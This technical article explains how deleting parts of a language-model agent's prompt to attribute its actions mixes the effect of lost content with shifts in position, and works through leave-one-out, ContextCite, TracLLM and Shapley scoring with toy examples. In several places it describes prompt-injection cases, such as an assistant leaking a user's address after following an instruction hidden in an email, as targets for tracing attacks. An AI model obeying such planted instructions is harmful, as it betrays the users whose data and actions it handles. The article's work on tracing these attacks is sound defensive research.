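# Positional confounds in context-ablation attribution for language model agents

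## What ablating an agent's context changes

Context attribution scores each part of a language model's prompt by how much it contributed to the model's output. The most direct method is ablation, which involves removing one part, running the model on the rest, and recording how much less likely the original output becomes. Researchers developed the method on questions answered from a set of documents, and some now apply it to agents, whose output may be an action with consequences. For example, *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it on an assistant that had sent a user's address to a stranger, and traces the leak to an instruction hidden in an email the assistant had opened.

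Deleting a passage from a prompt removes information, but it also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining text. Language models respond to changes in length and position too, so an ablation score can combine their effects with the effect of losing the passage's content.

### Agents, trajectories and support

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses "context" for the set of tokens the model can read at that step, and describes agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a function such as a web search, a file reader or a booking system. The model writes a tool call, and the software around the model (the harness) runs it and adds the result to the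 prompt as a tool output.

*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) defines a turn as one model call with its reasoning, tool calls and outputs, and a trajectory as the sequence of turns. Agents like those in the paper resend the entire trajectory to the model at every turn, so an investigator who has the log has the exact prompt that preceded any action, and can edit and resubmit it. Each piece of the prompt under study is a span, such as a document, a tool output, a message or a single sentence.

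Suppose an airline's agent ended a turn by cancelling a reservation, and that recorded tool call is the target action. One could delete an earlier tool output and let the agent carry on from there, but the agent may then do something else. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted old tool outputs from the trajectories of software-engineering agents, the agents often reread the same files. The share of reads that repeated earlier ones rose to as much as 7.5 times the normal level when the last two turns stayed intact, and 10.6 times when deletion was immediate. Rereading a file suggests that the agent lacked something, but it doesn't measure how much a missing output had mattered to a particular action, such as the cancellation.

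For that reason attribution methods usually hold the target action fixed and measure how probable the model makes it under each version of the prompt. The probability of a whole response, as Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write it, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the response so far. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a target action with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and a prompt C:

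support = log p(y₁ | C) + log p(y₂ | C, y₁) + log p(y₃ | C, y₁, y₂)

Suppose the three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The action then has probability 0.36, and its support, in natural logarithms, is −1.02. If deleting the tool output that contained the reservation number lowers the third probability to 0.1, the action's probability drops to 0.072 and its support to −2.63. The difference of 1.61 corresponds to a factor of five in probability. To measure this, the investigator runs the model on the edited prompt with the original action attached and reads off the probabilities, without having the model generate any new text.

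Measuring support values requires a model that exposes them. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that many deployed agents run on closed models that outsiders can reach only through a provider's interface, and its method uses small open models to analyse the trajectory instead. If a substitute model supplies the support values, any sensitivity to position in the scores comes from the substitute and may differ from that of the model that acted.

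### How a transformer knows position

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each token gathers information from other tokens through a weighting called attention. Attention alone captures almost nothing about token order, so transformers add a causal mask and a position encoding. The mask stops each token from attending to later ones. The encoding marks each token's position, most commonly by rotating its internal vectors through an angle that grows with position, which makes the attention between two tokens depend on how far apart they are (*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) gives the matrices). Both make a token's influence depend on its position. For a simplified, attention-only network, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the mask alone shifts influence towards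 the earliest tokens as layers are added, while encodings of this kind shift it towards nearby tokens.

### One deletion, counted in tokens

In this example, a system prompt (the standing instructions) of 1,000 tokens is followed by four tool outputs of 200, 500, 300 and 100 tokens, and then the agent's decision. The example leaves out the tool calls and reasoning that would normally come between the outputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ablate tokens by removing them, which moves all later tokens to earlier positions. The table shows the effect of removing the second output. Positions count from zero, and the gap is the distance from the end of a span to the start of the decision.

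| Span | Length | Start before | Start after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,100 | 600 |
| First output | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 400 |
| Second output | 500 | 1,200 | deleted | 400 | deleted |
| Third output | 300 | 1,700 | 1,200 | 100 | 100 |
| Fourth output | 100 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision | | 2,100 | 1,600 | | |

With the second output deleted, the third starts at token 1,200 instead of 1,700. The first output starts where it did before, but it is now 400 tokens from the decision instead of 900. The deletion brings earlier text closer to the decision, and shifts later text towards the start of the prompt without changing its distance from the decision. Deleting the fourth output would bring every other span 100 tokens closer to the decision and leave their starting points unchanged. Deleting the first would bring only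 the system prompt closer and shift the later outputs towards the start. Two ablation scores from the same trajectory therefore come from different rearrangements, which matters when someone ranks the spans by score.

One deletion has changed all of these together:

- the information available, since the contents of the second output are gone;
- the total length before the decision, from 2,100 tokens to 1,600;
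- the number of tool outputs, from four to three, so that the third output now occupies the second slot;
- the absolute positions of the third and fourth outputs;
- the distance from the system prompt and the first output to the decision;
- the neighbours, because the first output now runs straight into the third.

Removing an output also changes how the model represents the outputs after it. Under a causal mask, the representation of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so when the second output is removed, the third and fourth keep their wording but the model recomputes their representations without it. This recomputation affects price, because providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt that repeats the previous one. They can reuse stored computation for that part, but only up to the first token that differs. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues estimated costs under such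 pricing for 42 evaluations in which agents trimmed their older turns, and none cost less than keeping the full trajectory.

Ablation can also change document labels, a smaller problem that is easy to overlook. If a prompt numbers its documents, deleting the second turns "document 3" into "document 2", so a recorded answer that cites document 3 now refers to the wrong text or to nothing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, give every document a permanent identifier to prevent this.

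### Why the items on the list are separate variables

Experiments that vary one item on the list while holding some of the others fixed suggest that length alone doesn't explain the items' effects.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked models for the code. Liu varied the surrounding text while keeping the total length and the statement's position fixed. With neutral filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered at least 96% of questions correctly, even at 32,000 tokens. When the surrounding text instead contained statements in the same format, some giving the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. A plausible explanation is that attention divides a fixed total among all visible tokens in proportion to the exponential of their match scores, so a few near-copies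 reduce the original statement's share much more than a thousand irrelevant tokens do. Deleting a 500-token log of routine messages should therefore affect the remaining text quite differently from deleting a 500-token output that contradicts another one, even though both deletions shift it by the same amount. The experiment covers one artificial task and small models, and Liu did not intervene on attention directly, so support for this mechanism is only correlational.

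The number of spans also seems to matter, independently of their length. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions that require several documents. They kept the context length and the position of the relevant passages constant, and found that models had more trouble as the number of documents rose. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) varied length instead, using prompts in which a model must process many separate items. With the number of items fixed, padding each one from about 136 tokens to 326 left success rates broadly similar.

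The effect of distance to the decision is less settled. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, moved the evidence away from the question by inserting tokens that the model could not attend to, and performance fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 such tokens. Liu reproduced a loss of this kind on a multiple-choice test. In the retrieval task, however, the invisible filler greatly reduced performance while the same filler left visible did not, so an unfamiliar gap in the positions is a likelier cause there than distance itself. Evidence from ordinary prose favours distance over absolute position. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed one sentence at a time from fiction and TED transcripts and measured how much harder the following text became to predict.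 Once they had subtracted the average influence at each distance, no absolute position had a remaining effect of comparable size. This may well not hold for an agent's trajectory, which has fixed instructions at the top and blocks of machine output.

### The positional confound

In statistics, a confound is a second cause that varies along with the one under study, so the measured effect cannot be attributed to either one alone. The positional confound in an ablation score is the part caused by changes in the order, spacing and number of the spans rather than by the lost information. In a given prompt, it may be large, negligible or opposite in sign to the effect of the lost information.

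The definition becomes exact with the help of an imaginary prompt. Call it the emptied prompt: the span still takes up its place, but contributes nothing. Then

support(full) − support(deleted) = [support(full) − support(emptied)] + [support(emptied) − support(deleted)]

The first bracket is the effect of the lost information, and the second is the positional confound. The equation holds whatever the middle term is, because that term cancels. In practice, no text in a real prompt occupies 500 tokens and contributes nothing, so each proposed control is an attempt to approximate such text. Competition for attention of the kind Liu measured falls in the first bracket, because a rival statement draws attention through its content, which the emptied span would lack.

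In *Measuring GEO Visibility*, a survey of how to measure which sources shape the answers of AI search engines, Martinez (2026) says a removal rule should specify whether it compresses the context, which shifts later sources, or keeps those sources in their slots. Martinez also warns against assuming that filler is neutral. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise call plain removal a design choice and mention a placeholder as an alternative. Whether to count this shift as part of a span's effect depends on what the investigator wants to know.

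### A toy prompt with three outputs

An invented example makes the two brackets easy to compute. An agent has issued a refund, and its prompt held three tool outputs in this order:

- N, an irrelevant weather report, with strength 0;
- A, a policy page that supports the refund, with strength +2;
- B, a record that speaks against it, with strength −1.

Support for the refund is the sum of each output's strength times the weight of its slot. With three outputs in the prompt, the slots have weights 1, 0.5 and 1. With one or two outputs, every slot has weight 1. The full prompt therefore scores

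0 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 1 = 0

Support in the toy is relative to some baseline, since a real log probability can never be positive.

Deleting N moves A up to the first slot and B to the second, both with weight 1, so support rises to 2 − 1 = 1. Emptying N in place would have left support unchanged, because N's strength was already zero. The first bracket is therefore 0 and the second is −1, so the weather report's entire ablation score comes from the positional confound. A reader who took the score at face value would conclude that the weather had counted against the refund.

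This is a toy model, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than measured. Its weights depend only on slot and count, and it leaves out token lengths, distances and interactions between neighbours. The low weight in the middle loosely imitates the "lost-in-the-middle" pattern, which Wu and colleagues list among the known position biases. Models with this bias retrieve information less accurately from the middle of a long input than from either end.

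## Leave-one-out and surrogate-model scores

The weather report's score of −1 in the toy prompt is a leave-one-out score, the simplest kind of ablation score. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores with a fraction of the compute. ContextCite and TracLLM delete many spans at once and work out each span's share of the effect. All three methods remove the deleted text and join the text on either side of it.

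### One deletion at a time

The investigator deletes one span, measures how far support for the recorded action falls, puts the span back and moves on to the next. For a prompt C and a span sᵢ:

leave-one-out score of sᵢ = log p(action | C) − log p(action | C without sᵢ)

A positive score means the action became less likely without the span. In the cancelled-reservation example, the output containing the reservation number would score 1.61. Scoring every span in a prompt with 100 spans takes 101 runs of the model, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion.

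Leave-one-out fails when evidence is redundant. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One document in the prompt gives the date, and another contains an injected instruction to output that same date. If either is deleted, the model can still get the answer from the other, so both can score close to zero. This failure has nothing to do with position, so a wrong deletion score is not always due to a positional confound.

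### AttriBoT's economies

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) aimed to make leave-one-out scoring practical for models with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Their first speedup reuses the stored computation for the text before each deletion, as providers do for repeated prompt openings. This leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding errors. It avoids about half the arithmetic, averaged over all the spans, and made scoring 1.6 times faster in practice.

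The remaining ways to reduce computation are approximations. One is to delete whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. This assumes that the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences separately. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several Wikipedia paragraphs, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.97.

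Another way to speed up scoring is to use a smaller model from the same family, which only has to compute how probable the large model's response is under each version of the prompt. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The small model can also select which spans the large model re-scores. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten spans included 85% of those with outlying scores under the large model. Combined, the techniques were sometimes more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out, and attributing a response could take a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

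Liu and colleagues measure a shortcut's accuracy mainly by how well it recovers the spans that stand out under exact leave-one-out scoring. A good approximation will therefore reproduce any positional effect in the exact scores. The correlation of 0.97 doesn't show that position is harmless either, because if closing a gap changed support in proportion to the gap's length, five short gaps would have the same total effect as one long gap of the same combined length.

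Grouping and filtering also create new arrangements of the text. In one of the paper's examples, the method keeps two of a document's ten paragraphs, joins them, and deletes sentences from the result. A sentence from the ninth paragraph may then start a few lines into a prompt a fifth as long as the original, and its final score measures its effect there.

### ContextCite's random subsets

Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't delete spans singly. ContextCite draws random subsets of the spans, keeping each span with probability one half, and measures the probability of the original response under each subset. It then fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the language model's behaviour from the list of spans present. Writing vᵢ = 1 if span i is present and 0 if it is absent, and f(v) for the probability of the response, the formula is

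log [ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of span i. The left-hand side is the logit of the probability, which suits a linear fit better than the probability itself because it isn't confined to the range from 0 to 1. For small probabilities, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm. For larger ones, the same change in probability is a bigger change in the logit than in the logarithm. In the reservation example, the fall from 0.36 to 0.072 is 1.61 in logarithms and 1.98 in logits.

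ContextCite finds the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits the data. In the summarisation and question-answering sets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined, few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when deleted. When few spans matter, the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spans. In the paper's main example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

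ContextCite, using 32 ablations, matched or beat leave-one-out scoring and baselines built on attention weights, gradients and text similarity, for two models on three datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used it to look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. The injected text received the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and in 90% of a small handcrafted set of attacks against another model.

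According to the paper's appendix, the software builds an ablated prompt by joining the remaining sentences into one string. A HotpotQA document keeps its title as long as one of its sentences remains, so deleting the last remaining sentence also removes the title. If each of 98 sentences is kept independently with probability 1/2, the average ablated prompt has 49 sentences, and more than 95% of them have between 39 and 59. The full prompt that produced the response has a 1 in 2⁹⁸ chance of being drawn.

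A ContextCite weight is thus an average over prompts about half as long as the original, in which a sentence near the end has moved up by dozens of positions. Averaging should smooth out the peculiarities of any single arrangement, but it can't remove an effect that all the arrangements share. If every additional sentence makes a helpful passage slightly less effective, irrelevant sentences will tend to get slightly negative weights, and the LASSO penalty will set only the small ones to zero.

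Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that removing a sentence can change the meaning of its neighbours. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco.", "He" refers to Charlie, but it refers to John once the middle sentence is removed. They also expect the linear formula to fail when several spans contain the same information, since the response then changes only if all of them are removed. They suggest holding back a few ablations and checking the formula's predictions against them, but this check also relies on deletion.

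### TracLLM's group search

Agents and search systems can fill a prompt with hundreds of passages, and scoring each one against many random subsets soon takes a lot of computation. TracLLM first narrows down the candidates. The user chooses a number K of passages to find, and the method splits the context into somewhat more than K groups. It scores each group, keeps the K best, splits each of those in half, and repeats until every remaining group is a single passage.

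With 200 passages and K = 5, the first round compares eight groups of 25. The five winners contain 125 passages, and the next three rounds reduce these to about 60, 30 and 15. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the number of passages.

Any attribution method can supply the group scores. By default, Wang and colleagues run the search with three methods and give each passage the highest of its three scores, after doubling the leave-one-out score. One of the other methods measures how probable the response is when a group is the only context. The other estimates Shapley values, which average a group's contribution over many combinations with other groups. For this estimate they average only the largest fifth of the contributions, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning looks useless whenever the rest of the chain is missing.

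The paper defines a prompt as the instruction followed by the passages joined end to end, with removed passages left out. The prompts therefore range from a single group directly after the instruction to all the surviving groups but one. The longest prompt shrinks as the search discards groups, and in the last round the model reads about ten of the original 200 passages.

| Method | What happens to removed text | Prompts the model reads |
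|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Cut out, gap closed | The original minus one span |
| AttriBoT with grouping or filtering | Cut out, gap closed | The original minus a group or span, then a short prompt of high-scoring text minus one span |
| ContextCite | Cut out, remainder joined | Random subsets with about half the spans |
| TracLLM | Cut out, remainder joined | Single groups and combinations of groups, from a context that shrinks each round |

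### The toy prompt under both kinds of score

The toy prompt is small enough to list every subset. As before, N is the weather report (strength 0), A is the policy page (+2), and B is the contrary record (−1). Only the middle slot of the full prompt has a reduced weight, which is 0.5.

| Outputs present | Support for the refund |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| N | 0 |
| A | 2 |
| B | −1 |
| N, A | 2 |
| N, B | −1 |
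| A, B | 1 |
| N, A, B | 0 |

The leave-one-out scores come from the last four rows. Deleting N gives 0 − 1 = −1, deleting A gives 0 − (−1) = +1, and deleting B gives 0 − 2 = −2. If the investigator could empty a slot without closing it, A would stay in the middle with weight 0.5 whenever it was present, and the scores for N, A and B would be 0, +1 and −1.

The linear fit uses the whole table. Because every combination occurs once, the unpenalised weight of an output is the average support when that output is present minus the average support when it is absent. For N, the average is 0.25 when present (from 0, 2, −1 and 0) and 0.5 when absent (from 0, 2, −1 and 1), so its weight is −0.25. The same calculation gives weights of +1.75 for A and −1.25 for B.

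| Output | Leave-one-out, deleting | Leave-one-out, slots kept | Linear fit over all eight subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, weather report | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| A, policy page | +1 | +1 | +1.75 |
| B, contrary record | −2 | −1 | −1.25 |

N gets a negative score because its presence keeps A in the weak middle slot. Deleting B also moves A out of the middle, so half of B's score of −2 comes from losing the record and half from A's better slot. A's own score happens to have no positional part, because deleting A doesn't change the weight of either of the other outputs. If the agent had refused the refund, all the signs would reverse, and the weather report (N) would be scored as a reason for the refusal, with half the score of the contrary record (B).

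The fit dilutes N's error because only one of the eight subsets has a weak middle slot. Adding the weather report has an effect of −1 in one comparison and none in the other three, which averages to −0.25. A penalty can shrink this error but won't necessarily remove it. With ContextCite's setting of 0.01 in a standard LASSO on these eight rows, each weight moves only 0.04 towards zero, which leaves N at −0.21.

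How much random subsets dilute a positional effect in a real prompt depends on which subsets show the effect. In the toy example, it appears only in the full prompt, which is rare in a large random sample. An effect that also appears in half-length prompts would remain after averaging.

### Tests built on the same deletion

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution scores with two tests that later papers have widely adopted. The top-k drop deletes the k highest-scoring spans together and measures how far the log probability of the response falls. A larger fall indicates a better attribution. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, draws new random subsets of the spans, predicts each subset's effect by adding up the scores of its spans, and compares how the predictions and the measured probabilities rank the subsets. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

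Both tests delete text in the same way as the methods they judge. No method can beat leave-one-out scoring when k = 1, because the test measures how far a single deletion lowers the probability, and leave-one-out has already tried every single deletion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this by calling it an oracle for that case. ContextCite has a similar advantage on the LDS, which measures how well its formula predicts the results of further ablations like those it was fitted to. If deleting an irrelevant span always moves an important one to a better position, a score that includes this shift predicts the test results better than one that leaves it out.

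The toy prompt confirms this on a small scale. Over its eight subsets, the fitted weights of −0.25, +1.75 and −1.25 reach an LDS of 0.964. The weather report's content contributes nothing, so its correct weight is 0. Changing its weight from −0.25 to 0 while keeping the other two lowers the LDS to 0.962 and raises the fit's total squared error from 0.5 to 0.625. The differences are small, but the incorrect weight scores better on both measures.

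The fitted formula also explains about 95% of the variation in the table, but its largest error is on the full prompt, where it predicts 0.5 and the true support is 0. A formula can therefore have a high LDS and still predict poorly for the one arrangement in which the agent acted. Both tests are still useful for deciding which passages to trim from a prompt, because they measure the effect of deleting a passage, including the shifts in position it causes.

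*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and a fourth method on three models, and found that likelihood-based tests tend to favour methods that use the same perturbations as the tests. With Llama-3-8B on a question-answering set, ContextCite had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.97, AttriBoT 0.88 and TracLLM 0.64.

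On a multiple-choice cybersecurity dataset, they instead scored the methods by answer accuracy. They measured how much of the accuracy gained from the context remains when the model sees only the top-ranked passage, and how much is lost when that passage is removed. For the same model, TracLLM now scored highest at 0.61, compared with 0.38 for ContextCite and 0.31 for AttriBoT. The change of dataset may explain part of the reversal. The new measure uses accuracy instead of log probability but still deletes passages, so any positional effect remains.

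### Results with independent answers

A test avoids the circularity if the correct attribution is established in advance by something other than deletion. To do this, Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction five times at random places in documents averaging 11,000 words. They then split the documents into 100-word passages and used each method to find the five passages most responsible for the resulting wrong answer. Precision, the share of those five passages that contained inserted text, was 0.17 for leave-one-out, 0.68 for a Shapley estimate, 0.72 for ContextCite with 500 ablations and 0.94 for TracLLM.

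Leave-one-out disturbs the prompt least of these four methods but did worst, so rearrangement is unlikely to be the main source of error here. Redundancy is a better explanation, because deleting one of five copies of an instruction changes little. The simplest method, which scores each passage as if it were the only context, also reached 0.94 and took about 4 seconds per document, compared with 404 for TracLLM. But when the attack needed two passages together, it found only 14% of them with GPT-4o-mini, while TracLLM found 95%.

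Newer methods are faster than ContextCite and score higher on some measures of quality. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to cite its sources, rewarding it when a statement was more probable given only the cited sentences than given the rest of the context. On a benchmark where GPT-4o judged the citations, ContextCite averaged 64.3 out of 100 with 32 ablations and 68.9 with 256. The best version of SelfCite scored 79.1, although the model it started from already scored 73.8.

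The comparison isn't quite fair to ContextCite, because the benchmark checks whether a passage supports a statement, while ContextCite is designed to identify what caused the statement. SelfCite's reward also has a positional problem, because it compares a prompt of perhaps a few sentences with one that contains nearly the whole context, so the reward reflects their difference in length as well as in content.

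Several of the same researchers then moved away from repeated ablation with AT2, presented in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025). AT2 learns once how much each of a model's attention heads (the separate units that compute attention weights) should count, then predicts ablation effects from the weights alone. Training takes the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model, but attributing a response afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run, with results comparable to those of a surrogate fitted to many ablations. The training ablations hide tokens from attention instead of removing them, but the paper still evaluates AT2 by top-k drop and LDS. *AttnTrace* (2025) also uses attention weights and reports significantly better tracing than earlier methods.

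In the most recent comparison, *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a fact that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, typically a date, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that now gave the false date had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had answered from memory. This edit barely disturbs the arrangement of the passages, because a substituted year stays in the same place and takes up about as many tokens as the year it replaces.

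Leave-one-out scores on the unedited passages were weak predictors of the outcome. Across six models, they ranked a claim taken from the passages above one taken from memory between 54% and 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment doesn't show how much of that weakness comes from position. Memory can lower a deletion score without any rearrangement, because a model that already knows a date will still give it after the passage is deleted. Trinh and colleagues saw the same effect in scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which fell when they trained models on material that also appeared in the prompt, even though the passages still supported the answers.

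## Shapley scores and the two meanings of order

Leave-one-out scoring fails on redundant evidence because it measures a document's effect only when all the others are present. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it, measures each document's effect when added to every combination of the others and takes a weighted average. This is often described as averaging over all possible orders, meaning the orders in which documents are added to a growing set. The documents normally keep their original sequence in the prompt, so this averaging does not remove positional effects.

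### The formula and its axioms

Let the documents be the players, and call any subset of them a coalition. The value v(S) of a coalition S is the support for the target action when the prompt contains only the documents in S, minus the support when it contains none. With n documents, the Shapley value of document i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of documents in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The weights come from having the documents join one at a time in random order. In |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders, exactly the members of S join before i. So φᵢ is i's marginal contribution averaged over all joining orders.

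In the *Andor* example, two documents give the same release date. Suppose either one alone raises support by 3, and both together also raise it by 3. Whichever is added first contributes 3 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 1.5, while leave-one-out gives both 0.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, apply the rule to the sources behind an AI search engine's answer. They list four properties, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

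- Efficiency: the documents' values add up to the value of the full set.
- Symmetry: two documents have equal values if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a document that never changes the value of any coalition gets 0.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two other measures, each document's value is the sum of its values under those two.

An action's support is a sum over its tokens, so additivity lets an investigator compute Shapley values for each token of a tool call separately and then add them.

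### Joining order and text order

A coalition is a set, so its members have no order, but a prompt needs one. The documents that are present are usually kept in their original order. In the toy prompt with outputs N, A and B, if B joins first, then N, then A, the model receives B, then N followed by B, and finally N, A, B. It never receives them in the order B, N, A, in which they joined.

Eight documents can join in 40,320 orders but form only 255 non-empty coalitions, so 255 prompts are enough for an exact calculation. If the documents appeared in the prompt in the order they joined, there would be 109,600 different prompts, and an exact calculation of an order-sensitive Shapley value requires all of them.

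When documents keep their original sequence, a document's original place limits which slots it can occupy. The document at place i has i − 1 documents ahead of it in the text. Each of these joins before it in half of all joining orders, so on average (i − 1)/2 of them are present when it joins. Among the first i documents, document i is equally likely to be the first to join, the second, or any later one up to the i-th, so it enters the prompt in each of the slots 1 to i with probability 1/i.

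Averaging over joining orders doesn't balance the slots. With ten tool outputs, the first always enters in slot one. The fifth enters only in slots one to five, each equally often. The tenth enters in slot 5.5 on average, and it always comes last, directly before the decision.

Distances behave the same way. In the earlier trajectory with outputs of 200, 500, 300 and 100 tokens, the first output was 900 tokens from the decision. When it joins a coalition, each later output is present half the time, so the first output's average distance is 450 tokens. The fourth output is always at distance 0, but its average starting position drops from token 2,000 to token 1,500.

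If a model is more influenced by text close to the decision, the last output has that advantage in every comparison that enters its score. Some investigators may want to count this advantage, since the output was in that position when the agent acted. But the score doesn't measure how much the same content would have mattered elsewhere in the prompt.

### Shapley values in the toy prompt

For the toy prompt's weather report (N), policy page (A) and contrary record (B), deleting absent outputs and closing the gaps gives these marginal contributions:

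| Joining order | N adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, A, B | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| N, B, A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A, N, B | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| A, B, N | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| B, N, A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B, A, N | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1/3 | +5/3 | −4/3 |

If the slots of absent outputs stayed empty, each output would contribute the same amount in every joining order, and the Shapley values would equal the slot-keeping leave-one-out scores of 0, +1 and −1.

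Because Shapley values are additive, the difference between the two sets of values is also a set of Shapley values, for the part of the support that comes from rearrangement alone. The difference is −1/3 for N, +2/3 for A and −1/3 for B. A's leave-one-out score had no positional part, but its Shapley value has one because A has full weight in every smaller coalition, which it did not have in the prompt the agent acted on.

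These positional parts add up to zero. Deletion and slot-keeping give the same value for the full prompt and, in this toy example, for the empty one, so by efficiency both sets of Shapley values have the same total. The confound moves credit from one output to another without changing the sum, so checking that the scores add up to the total support won't reveal it.

### Why an irrelevant document can have a non-zero score

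The content of the weather report (N) is irrelevant to the refund, but N's Shapley value is −1/3. This doesn't violate the null-player axiom, which applies only to a player that changes no coalition's value. In the deletion game, N isn't a null player because support falls from 1 to 0 when it joins A and B.

The axiom does not hold under a looser reading, in which a document without relevant information must score zero. Symmetry also fails if it is read loosely to mean that identical documents must score the same. Two word-for-word copies of a page are interchangeable if they are adjacent, because dropping either one leaves the same prompt. If another document is between them, the prompt depends on which copy is dropped, so the copies can have different values.

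Real models respond to text without content too. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked models to choose between a cheaper, slower flight and a more expensive, faster one. Adding five blank lines after the question lowered the probability that Google's Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. This was one of two cases Mohammadi picked to illustrate the effect, so its size isn't typical. But for three of the four models, some number of extra line breaks changed the score on all sixteen flight questions.

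Patel and colleagues found something similar with documents. A model answered a question about the writer Connie May Fowler twice, once from four relevant sources and once with an irrelevant source added. The two answers meant the same, but the same model, acting as judge, consistently gave the first 0.3 out of 1 and the second 1.0. The irrelevant source's marginal contribution to that coalition was therefore 0.7. The judge was reacting to a difference in wording, but the example doesn't show whether the extra source changed the wording through its content, its position or the added length.

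### Document values for payment

Much of the interest in document-level Shapley values comes from the question of how to pay the people whose writing goes into an AI-generated summary. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) consider how a platform could do this in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*. They chose 24 Amazon products, wrote two questions about each, and retrieved the eight most relevant reviews for every question. GPT-4o wrote a summary from each of the 255 non-empty subsets of the eight reviews, then scored each summary four times, from 0 to 10, for how well it covered the product's characteristics. The exact calculation cost about $1.30 per question. At the same price per prompt, covering every order of the reviews in each subset would cost about $560 per question.

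For a question about the quality of a game controller, the eight Shapley values ranged from 0.17 to 1.83. The lowest was for a review that was mostly about fast shipping and a happy grandson, and the highest was for one that compared the controller with a bad one from eBay. The values add up to 9.00, which, by the efficiency property, is the score of the summary written from all eight reviews.

Each coalition of reviews produces a new summary, so the Shapley values measure how good a summary the reviews make possible, not how much each review contributed to one particular text. This makes them different from support for a recorded action.

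Ye and Yoganarasimhan use one prompt per subset and number the reviews in it from 0, so a review's number depends on which others are present. The robustness checks they list change the judge, the summarising model and the number of retrieved reviews, but not the order of the reviews in the prompt. The ranking of reviews hardly changed when they retrieved four, six or eight (the median rank correlation was 1.00).

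To reduce computation, they also tested Cluster Shapley, which merges similar reviews into a single player and splits that player's value equally among them. Its values differed from the exact ones by an average of 12% when it used 60% of the full computation, and 26% when it used 2%. Dividing the total equally among all the reviews gave an average error of 158%. Merging also changes the layout, since the first and sixth reviews of the controller become neighbours when they form one player, and the measured error includes any effect of this regrouping.

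### MaxShapley's route around deletion

Patel and colleagues compared their method, MaxShapley, with exact Shapley values. To compute the exact values, they had a model answer again from each of the 64 subsets of six sources and a judge grade each answer. MaxShapley avoids these repeated runs. A model splits the original answer into key points and rates from 0 to 1 how well each source supports each point. A coalition's value is the highest rating among its members for each point, averaged over all points. The rest of the calculation uses only arithmetic.

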